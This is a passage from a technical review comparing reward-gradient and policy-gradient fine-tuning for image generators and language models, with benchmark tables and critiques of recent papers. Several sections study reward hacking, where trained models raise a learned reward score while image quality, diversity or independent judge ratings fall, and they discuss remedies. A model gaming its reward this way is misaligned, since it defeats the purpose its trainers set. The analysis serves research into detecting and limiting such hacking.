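$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\mathcal A$ is a random set of steps. This keeps only direct effects. FlowBP-Bridge adds one indirect link between the earlier and later steps, and FlowBP-Lagrange makes LeapAlign's leaps more accurate by using several velocities for each.

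Wang and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev model with HPSv2.1 as the reward, for 300 updates of 64 images each, or 19,200 images in all. They also tested GenEval, a benchmark that uses vision models to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
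| Original model | None | 0.302 | 63.3% |
| ReFL | One random late step | 0.393 | 65.9% |
| DRaFT-LV | The last step | 0.390 | 68.3% |
| DRTune | Several, with no links | 0.392 | 66.8% |
| LeapAlign | Two, linked | 0.406 | 67.4% |
| FlowBP-Sparse | Several, with no links | 0.408 | 68.2% |
| FlowBP-Bridge | Several, with one link | 0.412 | 68.8% |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | Several, in two linked leaps | 0.413 | 69.9% |

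The crude one-step methods achieved about four fifths of the best gain in HPSv2.1. The evidence on layout is mixed. Liang and colleagues saw that images kept a similar layout after training with ReFL or DRaFT-LV, yet here DRaFT-LV scored higher on GenEval than LeapAlign. The indirect effect also seems to matter little, since removing it lowered LeapAlign's HPSv2.1 score only from 0.409 to 0.406.

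### Policy gradients that need fewer images

Methods that use only the reward's value have also improved. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, apply GRPO to flow models by treating every noisy sampling step as an action.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, point out a source of noise in this approach. If an image earns a high reward, the update reinforces each step in the direction the random noise pushed it, which may not be the direction of the finished image.

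DiffusionNFT discards the intermediate steps. It takes the finished image, mixes it with fresh noise as in pre-training, and trains the network to predict the direction between them. Choi and colleagues show that its loss is equivalent to

$$w\,\big\|v_\theta-(\epsilon-x_0)\big\|^2+(\bar\beta-w)\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\text{anc}}\big\|^2,\qquad w=2r-1$$

where $r$ is the reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\bar\beta$ is a constant, and $v_{\text{anc}}$ is the prediction of a running average of recent models. An image with $r=1$ has a weight of $+1$ and pulls the model towards producing it again. One with $r=0$ has a weight of $-1$ and pushes the model away. The second term limits how far the model moves. Since the sampler no longer has to be noisy, the program can use a fast deterministic one.

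Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, derive a similar method, RAM, whose anchor is the original model. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's checker as the reward. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 updates to raise the score from 0.64 to 0.95, and RAM needed about one-fiftieth as many. Each update used 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, so RAM used roughly 115,000 images and Flow-GRPO more than 5.7 million. In a separate comparison, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, found that DiffusionNFT reached 0.95 about 24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

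Neither experiment included a direct-gradient method, so these factors measure how much policy gradient methods have improved, but not how close they have come to direct gradients. Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on FLUX.1-dev, with the same prompts and number of iterations. On HPSv3, a preference model that none of the methods optimised, the original model scored 13.5, the policy gradient method DanceGRPO scored 14.8, and the direct-gradient methods ReFL and LeapAlign scored 15.5 and 15.8. On GenEval, the policy gradient method MixGRPO scored 72.3%, behind LeapAlign's 74.2% but ahead of every older direct-gradient method. Methods can use different numbers of images per iteration, so this isn't a comparison at equal rollouts.

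Comparing results across papers suggests that using the slope still greatly reduces the number of images needed. On PickScore, another preference model, LeapAlign gained 3.0 points with about 19,200 images and ReFL gained 2.4. RAM gained 1.9 points with about 346,000. The ratio is only a rough guide because the starting models and prompts differed and RAM's anchor restrained it by design.

A reward's gradient is less useful if that reward isn't the one you want to improve. GenEval's checker can't be differentiated because it applies rules to the output of its vision models, so LeapAlign trained on HPSv2.1 instead and reached 74% on GenEval. RAM trained on the checker's own score and reached 97% from almost the same starting score.

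### A contrary result

Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, found that policy optimisation did better than direct backpropagation at making a slow diffusion model faster. A student that starts with the teacher's weights learns to produce in 8 steps what the teacher produces in 256. Both start from the same noise, and the reward is the similarity between their finished images, measured by one or more image encoders. ReDiF optimises this reward with PPO, without a critic. The direct backpropagation version used the same reward, starting weights, batch size and number of epochs.

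They measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of image features in a generated set and a real set. A lower FID means better quality. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

| Task | Reward | Direct backpropagation | ReDiF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, 256 steps to 8 | CLIP | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| ImageNet-64, 256 steps to 8 | Four encoders | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
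| COCO, 50 steps to 5 | CLIP | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| COCO, 50 steps to 5 | Four encoders | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

The second gap on ImageNet-64 is smaller than the spread between ReDiF's seeds, so it could be due to chance. The gaps on COCO are several times the spread. With the CLIP reward, direct backpropagation didn't improve on the untrained 5-step student, whose FID was 31.45.

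Two other differences may have contributed. The direct-gradient version backpropagated through only part of the chain, to fit in one processor's memory, so the earliest steps received no gradient. It also used a deterministic sampler, while PPO's sampler added noise at each step. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using the reward's gradient.

FID was also not the reward, so direct backpropagation may have raised the similarity score just as much, or more, without improving the images. That would still be a practical drawback, but the cause would be reward hacking rather than slow learning.

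The task also suits policy gradients unusually well. The student starts close to its goal and takes only a few steps, so each reward depends on fewer random choices. ReDiF needed only 3,200 rollouts on ImageNet-64, far fewer than the methods that train on GenEval.

### Whether reward gradients make hacking worse

Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue that pathwise gradients exploit a reward model more readily than policy gradients do. A pathwise gradient follows the encoder's slope exactly, even in directions that raise the score without improving the image, whereas a policy gradient follows it only on average, and the sampler's noise smooths out small irregularities.

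The rippled reward from the theory, $R(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x)$, shows how this could happen. A generator with no noise in its output can climb from the bottom of a ripple to the top, gaining about 0.2 in reward while $x$ changes by only about 0.03. If the sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, no setting of the generator can keep its outputs at the top of a ripple, so only the underlying slope affects training. The protection in this example comes from the noise, so a pathwise gradient through the same noisy sampler would, on average, also have it.

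Clark and colleagues showed that training with direct gradients can expose such weaknesses. They trained the generator to produce pictures of mice that an image classifier, used as the reward, would label as cats. The images had cat-like textures, but the animals' shapes hardly changed. Models they trained on human preferences also added detail everywhere, even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score by 0.018, less than a quarter of the 0.077 gained by training on HPSv2 itself. Much of the improvement was therefore specific to one reward model.

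Policy gradients can also produce severe reward hacking. When Bergmeister and colleagues rewarded legible text in images, DiffusionNFT reached a text score of 0.96, but its score on ImageReward, a separate preference model, fell from 0.82 to $-0.97$. When ReDiF was trained for too long, its images developed artefacts while the reward kept rising.

Passaro and colleagues compared the methods at equal reward by stopping each one when it reached about 0.95 on GenEval. They measured drift as the Fréchet distance between each method's images and the original model's, and diversity as the average visual difference between images for the same prompt.

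| Method | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 0.302 |
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 114 | 0.155 |
| DiffusionNFT | 24 | 144 | 0.109 |
| RAM, moderate KL penalty | 57 | 117 | 0.170 |

DiffusionNFT learned faster than Flow-GRPO but did more damage. RAM learned faster than both and did about as little damage as Flow-GRPO, so faster learning doesn't have to mean more reward hacking at a given level of reward.

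None of these methods used reward gradients. Liang and colleagues' comparison included them, and its results don't show that they were worse over 300 iterations. LeapAlign, trained only on HPSv2.1, raised a separate image-prompt matching score from 3.45 to 3.50, while MixGRPO, trained on three rewards, lowered it to 3.44. That score also comes from a learned model, which could share some of HPSv2.1's mistakes.

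Direct gradients probably reach the point of overoptimisation after fewer images because they raise the reward faster. It is still unclear whether they do more damage by the time they reach a given reward. Testing this would require training the same model on the same reward with each kind of gradient, then comparing drift, diversity and human ratings at matched rewards.

### Remedies

Clark and colleagues compared three remedies by training on HPSv2 and evaluating on PickScore. Shrinking the trained adapter by a constant factor, which moves the model partway back to the original, worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. Shrinking also needs only one training run, while a KL penalty needs a separate run for each strength. They also tried to stop the collapse in variety by randomly disabling parts of the aesthetic reward network, but the images still became alike even with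 95% of it disabled.

LeapAlign and FlowBP minimise $\max(0,\lambda-R)$, which stops rewarding an image once its score $R$ passes a threshold $\lambda$. With HPSv2.1 they set the threshold at 0.55, but average scores after training were about 0.41. Few images may have reached the threshold, so the results give little evidence about whether it prevents reward hacking.

Researchers disagree about KL penalties. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) concluded that a penalty mainly delays hacking, because runs with and without one looked similar at similar rewards. It proposes training on several rewards at once. Passaro and colleagues found a larger benefit from the penalty. On the text task, a stronger penalty reduced drift from 219 to 137 at the same reward and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192, although training took twice as long. A penalty can slow training considerably.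 With one, DiffusionNFT reached only 0.72 on GenEval after 400 updates, according to *GARDO* (2025).

The KL penalty in these methods acts on the network's predicted velocities, so it controls the variety of the finished images only indirectly. The October 2026 paper by Passaro and colleagues adds a term that acts on the images themselves. One version gives each image $x$ the bonus

$$\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\,\rho(x,x')-\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\,\rho(x,y)$$

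where $\rho$ measures the distance between two images, $p$ is the current model and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the original. The first term rewards images that differ from the model's other outputs, and the second penalises images far from what the original model produced.

Suppose that images are single numbers, $\rho$ is the ordinary distance between them, and the original model produced 0 and 10 equally often. The current model now produces 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. An output of 10 is on average 1 away from the current outputs and 5 away from the original ones, so its bonus is $1-5=-4$. An output of 0 gets a bonus of $9-5=+4$. If the model produces 0 and 10 equally often again, both bonuses are zero.

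Passaro and colleagues added three versions of this bonus to RAM and ran each with three seeds. At a GenEval score of 0.96, RAM with its best KL penalty had a drift of 120 and a diversity of 0.174, while the new versions had drifts of 111 to 114 and diversities of 0.193 to 0.225. Their updates took 3% to 9% longer. Even the most diverse version lost about a quarter of the original model's diversity.

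These tests used the bonus only as a number added to each image's advantage, without reward gradients. Flow Density Control, an earlier method, differentiates penalties of this kind, so the approach could in principle be combined with direct gradients.

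## Experiments that pass reward gradients into text models

Training an image generator on the reward's gradient can greatly reduce the number of images needed, but in a language model the sampling step blocks that gradient. Some researchers replace sampling with a smooth approximation and backpropagate through it. Others keep the policy gradient and use the reward's gradient only to divide credit among tokens. Still others leave the model unchanged and use the reward's gradient to steer its output.

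### Training through the sampled tokens

In an early attempt, *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a dialogue system for tasks such as booking tickets, using a reward network that had learned to rank whole dialogues. They chose Gumbel-softmax because REINFORCE was too noisy with a vocabulary of more than 30,000 tokens. Their system did well on MultiWOZ 2.0, a standard dialogue benchmark, but they rewarded each turn separately, and the reward gradient was only part of the training signal because they added a supervised loss that kept the system close to recorded conversations.

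*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with policy gradients. The task was to continue the opening of an IMDB film review so that the review was positive. The policy was Qwen3-4B with a LoRA adapter. The reward model was the same network with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 reviews, so both models used the same tokeniser. Responses had at most 64 tokens.

Plain GRADE gives Gumbel-softmax blends of tokens to the reward model and feeds each blend back into the policy as its next input. GRADE-STE, the straight-through version, gives both models real tokens. Every method in the comparison made 250 updates with 16 rollouts each, or 4,000 rollouts in total.

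| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation of the gradient | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.590 ± 0.393 | 68.44 | 2 hours |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 ± 0.344 | 0.003 | 2 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 ± 0.378 | 0.050 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 0.510 ± 0.313 | – | 1.5 hours |

Nel doesn't define the ± figures, but they are about the size expected for the spread between individual reviews. If so, the average over 25,000 test prompts is accurate to about 0.002, and these four trained models do differ. The ± figures don't measure how much the results would change with another training run, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Its significance tests compare rewards from the last 50 updates of each run, so they don't measure variation between runs either.

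The paper describes GRADE-STE's gradient variance as over 14 times lower than REINFORCE's, but the underlying figures are standard deviations, so the variance would be about 200 times lower. Neither number is enough to determine how many rollouts the method saves, because that depends on the noise relative to the size of the true gradient. The straight-through gradient is also biased, and neither number measures bias.

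Plain GRADE's results contradict the paper's proposition that a Gumbel-softmax gradient never has more variance than REINFORCE's. Its gradients exploded, as gradients through long chains often do. The temperature was also supposed to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 updates, but training stopped after 250, when it was still 1.82, so the policy trained on heavily blended tokens. Its reward during training stayed near 0.35, although its real text scored 0.59 at test time.

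The comparison methods were weak. REINFORCE used only a running average of past rewards as its baseline, and the paper did not test RLOO or GRPO. All methods shared one learning rate. REINFORCE ended with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model of nearly zero, while GRADE-STE's was between 10 and 12. A noisier gradient in REINFORCE would produce this difference, since updates that keep changing direction cancel out. But a higher learning rate or several rollouts per prompt might have fixed this, and REINFORCE could have generated twice as many rollouts in the time GRADE-STE took. The paper gives no test score for the untrained model, so REINFORCE and PPO may have learned almost nothing.

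GRADE-STE's large divergence is a problem because training was supposed to maximise the reward minus 0.1 times the divergence. If the reported divergence is the one in that formula, GRADE-STE's penalty was 1.0 to 1.2 against a reward of 0.763, which makes its total negative. REINFORCE's total would be only slightly below its reward of 0.617, so it would have done better on the stated objective. The test score also came from the same classifier that supplied the training reward, and no second judge checked whether the reviews still read well.

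The task also suits the method because a sentiment classifier responds to many individual words, so its gradient at one word is probably a fair guide to the effect of replacing that word with another. The GRADE-STE results are good evidence that straight-through gradients can quickly change a large language model's behaviour on a short task with a smooth reward, but weak evidence that they beat a well-tuned policy gradient.

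The approach may work better with a small vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* uses Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate rewards through the entire generation process for DNA and proteins, which have 4 and 20 basic symbols.

### Blended tokens without the reward's slope

*SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gumbel-softmax but not the reward's gradient. The model reasons in blends of token embeddings, then writes its answer in ordinary tokens, which a verifier marks right or wrong. As in GRPO, the update multiplies the resulting advantage by the gradient of a log-probability, but for the reasoning steps this is the log-probability of the Gumbel noise rather than of a token.

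In the earlier example with three tokens, A, B and C had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise favoured B most and C somewhat. If the answer turns out to be better than average, the two methods change the tokens' logits in these proportions:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, after sampling B | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| SofT-GRPO | −0.58 | +0.42 | +0.16 |

SofT-GRPO makes C more likely because the noise raised C's score. But at the method's temperature of 0.1, C makes up almost none of the blend in this example, so it had almost no effect on the answer. Reinforcing C only adds variance to the gradient estimate.

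Zheng and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and the three models, SofT-GRPO beat GRPO by 0.13 points on the first try and by 2.19 points within 32 tries. The 0.13-point gain is negligible, and the larger gain depends on very few problems. For the smallest model, four AIME and AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 2.8 points gained within 32 tries. In the main tests, SofT-GRPO also sampled at a higher temperature than GRPO, which by itself makes repeated attempts more varied. However, Zheng and colleagues found an advantage at other temperatures as well.

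Training collapsed when they raised the Gumbel-softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, and also when they stopped excluding the least likely tokens. They suspect that the blends had drifted too far from any real token's embedding. Any method that feeds blends back into the policy could have the same problem, whether or not it uses the reward's gradient.

### Dividing credit with the reward's slope

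Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, use the reward model's slope to divide GRPO's advantage unevenly among the tokens of a response. Their method, DATC, samples and scores responses exactly as GRPO does. It then backpropagates each score to the reward model's input and uses a straight-through estimator to turn the result into a gradient $g_t$ with respect to the policy's logits at position $t$. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, $k_t$, is the direction in which GRPO pushes those logits when the advantage $A$ is positive. DATC compares the two directions and sets the token's weight:

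$$d_t=g_t\cdot k_t,\qquad w_t=T\,\frac{e^{Ad_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{Ad_s/\tau}}$$

The token's advantage becomes $w_tA$, and the weights always average 1. Suppose a response has three tokens with $d=1$, 0 and $-1$, and $\tau=1$. If $A=+1$, the weights are 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the reward goes to the first token, which the reward model's slope favours. If $A=-1$, the order reverses and most of the punishment goes to the third token. DATC also rescales $d$ within each response and raises $\tau$ until every weight lies between 1/4 and 4.

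DATC still uses the actual score to determine whether to reinforce a response, and uses the biased slope only to determine where in the response to apply the reinforcement. This limits the harm a misleading slope can do to a single token. However, DATC's gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, because the weights depend on the sampled tokens.

Hu and colleagues trained on general instructions with 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models, using the same number of rollouts for DATC and GRPO. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to reference answers. The DATC figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds, but no spread is reported for GRPO.

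| Starting model | AlpacaEval: GRPO | AlpacaEval: DATC | Arena-Hard: GRPO | Arena-Hard: DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 37.4% | 49.6 ± 1.1% | 28.5% | 39.3 ± 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 72.8% | 73.7 ± 1.6% | 73.6% | 74.9 ± 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 9.7% | 12.6 ± 0.9% | 2.8% | 5.1 ± 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 21.6% | 27.1 ± 1.3% | 8.4% | 9.4 ± 0.6% |

DATC's gains on the Qwen instruct model are smaller than the spread between seeds, but its gains on the Qwen base model are too large to dismiss. Training took only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. In the run where the paper compares response lengths, DATC averaged 498 tokens and GRPO 605, so longer responses do not explain DATC's gain there.

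A control experiment on the Qwen base model supports the explanation. When Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's, so the benefit comes from putting the weights on the right tokens. When they ignored the angle between $g_t$ and $k_t$ and used only the lengths of the two vectors, the policy became much worse than before reinforcement learning, with a win rate of 1.5%, so bad weights can evidently ruin a run even when each one stays within limits.

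The maximum weight also affects the win rate, which was 41.5%, 49.6% and 46.0% with limits of 2, 4 and 8. The main results use the best of these limits, so they may be slightly optimistic. An earlier method called P2T, which uses the reward model's gradient but not the direction of the policy update, scored 36.4%, no better than GRPO, so the gradient seems to help only if the algorithm uses it well.

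### Steering and mismatched tokenisers

GRADE and DATC need the policy and the reward model to share a tokeniser. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, tested what happens when the tokenisers differ. Their method, EntRGi, works with diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in a few tokens at each step, in any order. At each step, the model predicts a distribution over tokens for each blank. Before the model fills in the next tokens, EntRGi shifts these distributions to raise the reward, usually three times, without changing the model's parameters.

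For each blank, the reward model receives a mixture of a sampled token's embedding and the average embedding under the predicted distribution:

$$e=(1-w)\,e_{\text{average}}+w\,e_{\text{sampled}},\qquad w=\frac{H}{\log K}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and $K$ is the vocabulary size. The gradient flows through the average embedding. The aim is to use this average where the model is confident, and a real token where the average would not resemble any token. With $\log K\approx11$, a blank with two equally likely tokens has $w=0.06$, and one with 100 equally likely tokens has $w=0.42$, so even quite uncertain blanks receive mostly the average.

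The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model Dream at the higher of two sampling temperatures, averaged over three sets of prompts. The reward reported is the highest among four responses to each prompt. A separate 72-billion-parameter judge model also rated the responses.

| Method | Reward | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4, no steering | 3.25 | 4.03 |
| Average embeddings only | 3.90 | 4.07 |
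| Straight-through with sampled tokens | 3.53 | 4.05 |
| EntRGi | 4.02 | 4.09 |

EntRGi's reward was 0.77 higher than best-of-4's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the reward model predicts that people would prefer EntRGi's response 68% of the time. The separate judge's ratings improved much less, and they collapsed with more than four gradient updates per step, a sign of reward hacking. The comparison also favours the steered methods, because they query the reward model several times at every step, while best-of-4 queries it once per finished response. With equal compute, the unsteered model could generate many more than four responses to choose from.

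Tejaswi and colleagues tested mismatched tokenisers with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model that shares 55% of its vocabulary with a Llama reward model and 45% with a Qwen one. EntRGi represents each unshared token by a vector of zeros, so the reward gradient carries no information about whether that token is good or bad. If a blank's distribution puts 60% of its probability on such a token, the average embedding reflects only the other 40%. Steering still raised the reward by 0.6 to 1.1 points over best-of-4. Common words may be more likely to appear in both vocabularies, so the signal probably covers a larger share of the text than of the vocabulary.

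They also trained the model on the steered responses, to make it more likely to produce them without steering. On one set of chat prompts, Dream's reward was up to 0.90 points higher than with diffu-GRPO, a version of GRPO for diffusion models, after the same number of training steps. The paper reports this as a 70% improvement, but percentages mean little for a score whose zero point is arbitrary. With LLaDA and a mismatched reward model, the largest lead was 0.52 points. The method saves prompts and rollouts more reliably than it saves compute, because backpropagating through the reward model takes time. Training with steering took less wall-clock time in only one of four settings.

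### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev and colleagues suggest that ordinary GRPO may already benefit from something like a pathwise gradient. Let $h_t$ be the policy's hidden state at position $t$, the list of numbers it has computed there. The value $V_t$ is the expected future reward from that state, and the value gradient $G_t=\partial V_t/\partial h_t$ measures how changing the state would change that reward. A critic predicts only $V_t$, whereas $G_t$ would indicate how to improve the network's computation.

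If everything in the rollout were differentiable, backpropagation would carry a signal $\lambda_t$ from later positions to earlier ones, and the average of $\lambda_t$ would equal $G_t$. In a real language model, GRPO's backward pass computes a similar signal:

$$\hat\lambda_t=\frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}\sum_{k\ge t}A_k\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

Attention carries this signal backwards. What the signal lacks, compared with the differentiable rollout, is the path through the sampling step. The paper bounds the missing part of each step's Jacobian by

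$$C\sqrt{\frac{H_t}{\log K}}$$

where $H_t$ is the policy's entropy at that position, $K$ is the vocabulary size and $C$ is a constant for the network. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the square root is 0.09 at an entropy of 0.1 and 0.29 at an entropy of 1. Language models are nearly certain about many tokens, so the paper concludes that the missing part is usually small.

The total error is the sum of these gaps over all later tokens, each multiplied by the Jacobians in between. If the Jacobians neither magnify nor shrink changes, the bound for a 1,000-token response is about 1,000 times the gap for one step. If they magnify changes, the bound grows exponentially with response length. The bound therefore guarantees little for long reasoning, where an explanation is most needed.

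The argument starts from an exact result that assumes continuous actions, made by adding noise to a mean, and a reward that is differentiable in the action. Tokens satisfy neither assumption, but the proof for discrete tokens still relies on this result to match the two signals at each position. The paper also mistakenly takes $h_t$ from the network's last layer. In a transformer, later positions use only states from earlier layers, so $h_t$ cannot affect them and the signal that attention is supposed to carry would be zero. Using states from earlier layers would fix this.

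A simpler argument gives a stronger result. The score-function identity holds for any quantity that affects the policy's probabilities, including a hidden state:

$$\frac{\partial V_t}{\partial h_t}=\mathbb E\Big[R\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\Big]$$

Apart from the baseline and GRPO's rescaling, the expression inside the brackets is $\hat\lambda_t$. The backward pass therefore already gives, on average, the exact value gradient for real tokens at any entropy. The entropy bound measures the distance to a smoothed rollout's gradient, which is biased.

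But the identity holds for plain REINFORCE with any network, so the hypothesis can't rely on it to explain why critic-free methods do so well with language models in particular. The identity also holds only on average, so the estimate from one rollout is as noisy as before. Attention can spread a rollout's reward over earlier computations, but it adds no information about which of them contributed to it.

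The experiment tests a different part of the theory, a prediction of which models gain most from reinforcement learning. The predicted gain is proportional to the strength of the usable value gradient multiplied by the "reachable headroom":

$$\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\alpha R}\big]-\mathbb E[R]$$

Headroom is large when the policy sometimes does much better than its average. Asadulaev and colleagues trained 20 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, with GRPO for 10 to 30 updates each. The model had to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label.

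The predicted gain had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gain across 20 checkpoints. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Adding the starting reward to the prediction gave a correlation of about 0.73 with the final reward. This is weaker evidence that the gain can be predicted than the higher number suggests, because the starting reward is part of both the prediction and the final reward.

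The answer is a single token, so no credit has to pass between tokens and the experiment can't test the claim about attention. Unlike a verifier's reward, this reward is differentiable in the logits and, as defined, doesn't depend on which label the model samples. All rollouts for a prompt would therefore have the same reward, and GRPO's usual advantages would be zero. The training program must have compared rewards in some other way, perhaps across prompts.

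Reward variance alone may explain the correlation. For small $\alpha$, the headroom is approximately $\alpha/2$ times the variance of the reward, and Razin and colleagues had already shown that low reward variance makes the policy gradient vanish. A good control would test whether reward variance predicts the gains equally well. Asadulaev and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is partly a toy.

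### What a fair test on long reasoning would need

A fair comparison needs a reward that both kinds of gradient can use. One such reward is the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after its reasoning, which is differentiable, unlike a verifier's pass or fail. Either backpropagation or a policy gradient can optimise it, as a commenter notes in the online discussion *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*. The policy computes this reward itself, so the policy and the reward always share a tokeniser. Viteri and colleagues already train on a similar reward with a policy gradient.

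One version of the experiment would backpropagate the reward gradient through the reasoning tokens with a straight-through estimator, and the other would use GRPO or RLOO with at least 8 rollouts per prompt. Both should keep the direct term, which trains the model to predict the answer from fixed reasoning. Each method would need its own learning rate and several seeds. A verifier should grade sampled answers to new problems, in case the model learns to raise the correct answer's log-probability without reasoning better.

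Response length is the main obstacle. If each token magnified the gradient by 1%, the gradient would grow 1.9-fold over GRADE's 64 tokens, but by a factor of about $10^{35}$ over 8,192 tokens. Backpropagation through the sampled tokens must also proceed backwards one token at a time, whereas an ordinary policy gradient processes a finished response in parallel, so results should include training time as well as rollouts. Holding earlier tokens fixed, as DATC does when it computes slopes, could reduce the computation. That would leave out each token's effect on later ones, much as FlowBP-Sparse leaves out indirect effects between the steps of an image generator.

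It would also help to measure the bias of the straight-through gradient directly. Averaging the score-function gradient over many thousands of rollouts on a few problems would give a good estimate of the true gradient. Comparing its direction with that of the averaged straight-through gradient at several response lengths would show where the approximation becomes inaccurate.

No published experiment appears to meet these conditions. GRADE backpropagates the reward into the policy, but only for outputs of up to 64 tokens. SofT-GRPO trains on long reasoning but doesn't use the reward's gradient. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns a judge model's gradients into rewards for long, open-ended answers, but still trains the policy with a policy gradient.

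## What large training runs show

Most of the comparisons so far ran for hours or a few days. A method that learns fastest on the first day can fall behind later, so their results may not hold for the long runs in which developers train their main models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. (A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour.)

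### A curve with a ceiling

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they measured its success rate on 1,000 other problems from the same dataset, and they fitted a curve to the results:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent so far and $R_0$ is the starting success rate. $A$ is the ceiling, the success rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=1.9$, a run has made 79% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 93% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

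A change to the training method can raise the ceiling, or it can leave the ceiling alone and only bring the run there sooner. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues ignore differences smaller than 0.02. Three changes to their final recipe, ScaleRL, raised the ceiling by more than that:

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
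|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

The larger batch needs over four times as much compute as the smaller one to make half of its total gain. If both start from a success rate of 0.3, the fitted curves give 0.60 for the smaller batch and 0.53 for the larger one after 16,000 GPU-hours. The curves cross at about 38,000 GPU-hours, and by 100,000 the larger batch leads by 0.64 to 0.61. Anyone who chose a batch size from the scores at 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore pick the smaller one, which is the worse choice for a long run.

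Using a larger model raised the performance ceiling most, and the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pre-training loss performed better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with correlations between loss and performance of $-0.93$ to $-0.99$.

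### How well the early curve predicts the rest

In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained for another 50,000. The success rate followed the prediction closely.

This test was easier than it sounds, because the fitted curve put the run at 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000, a rise of at most 3 percentage points in the success rate. A forecast of no further progress would have been almost as accurate. The run with the larger model was a somewhat harder test, since the curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours predicted a rise of up to 6 points by 45,000.

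The predicted ceiling also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A power law fitted to the same first half of the longest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything, but the run levelled off near 0.65.

Shorter runs make the ceiling harder to estimate. Suppose $B=1$, and one run will gain 0.3 in total with a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,000 GPU-hours, while another will gain 0.6 with a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 20,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the gains are 0.027 and 0.029, a difference that noise would hide. After 100,000 GPU-hours, they are 0.27 and 0.50. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* raises this problem with its own runs, most of which ended well before levelling off.

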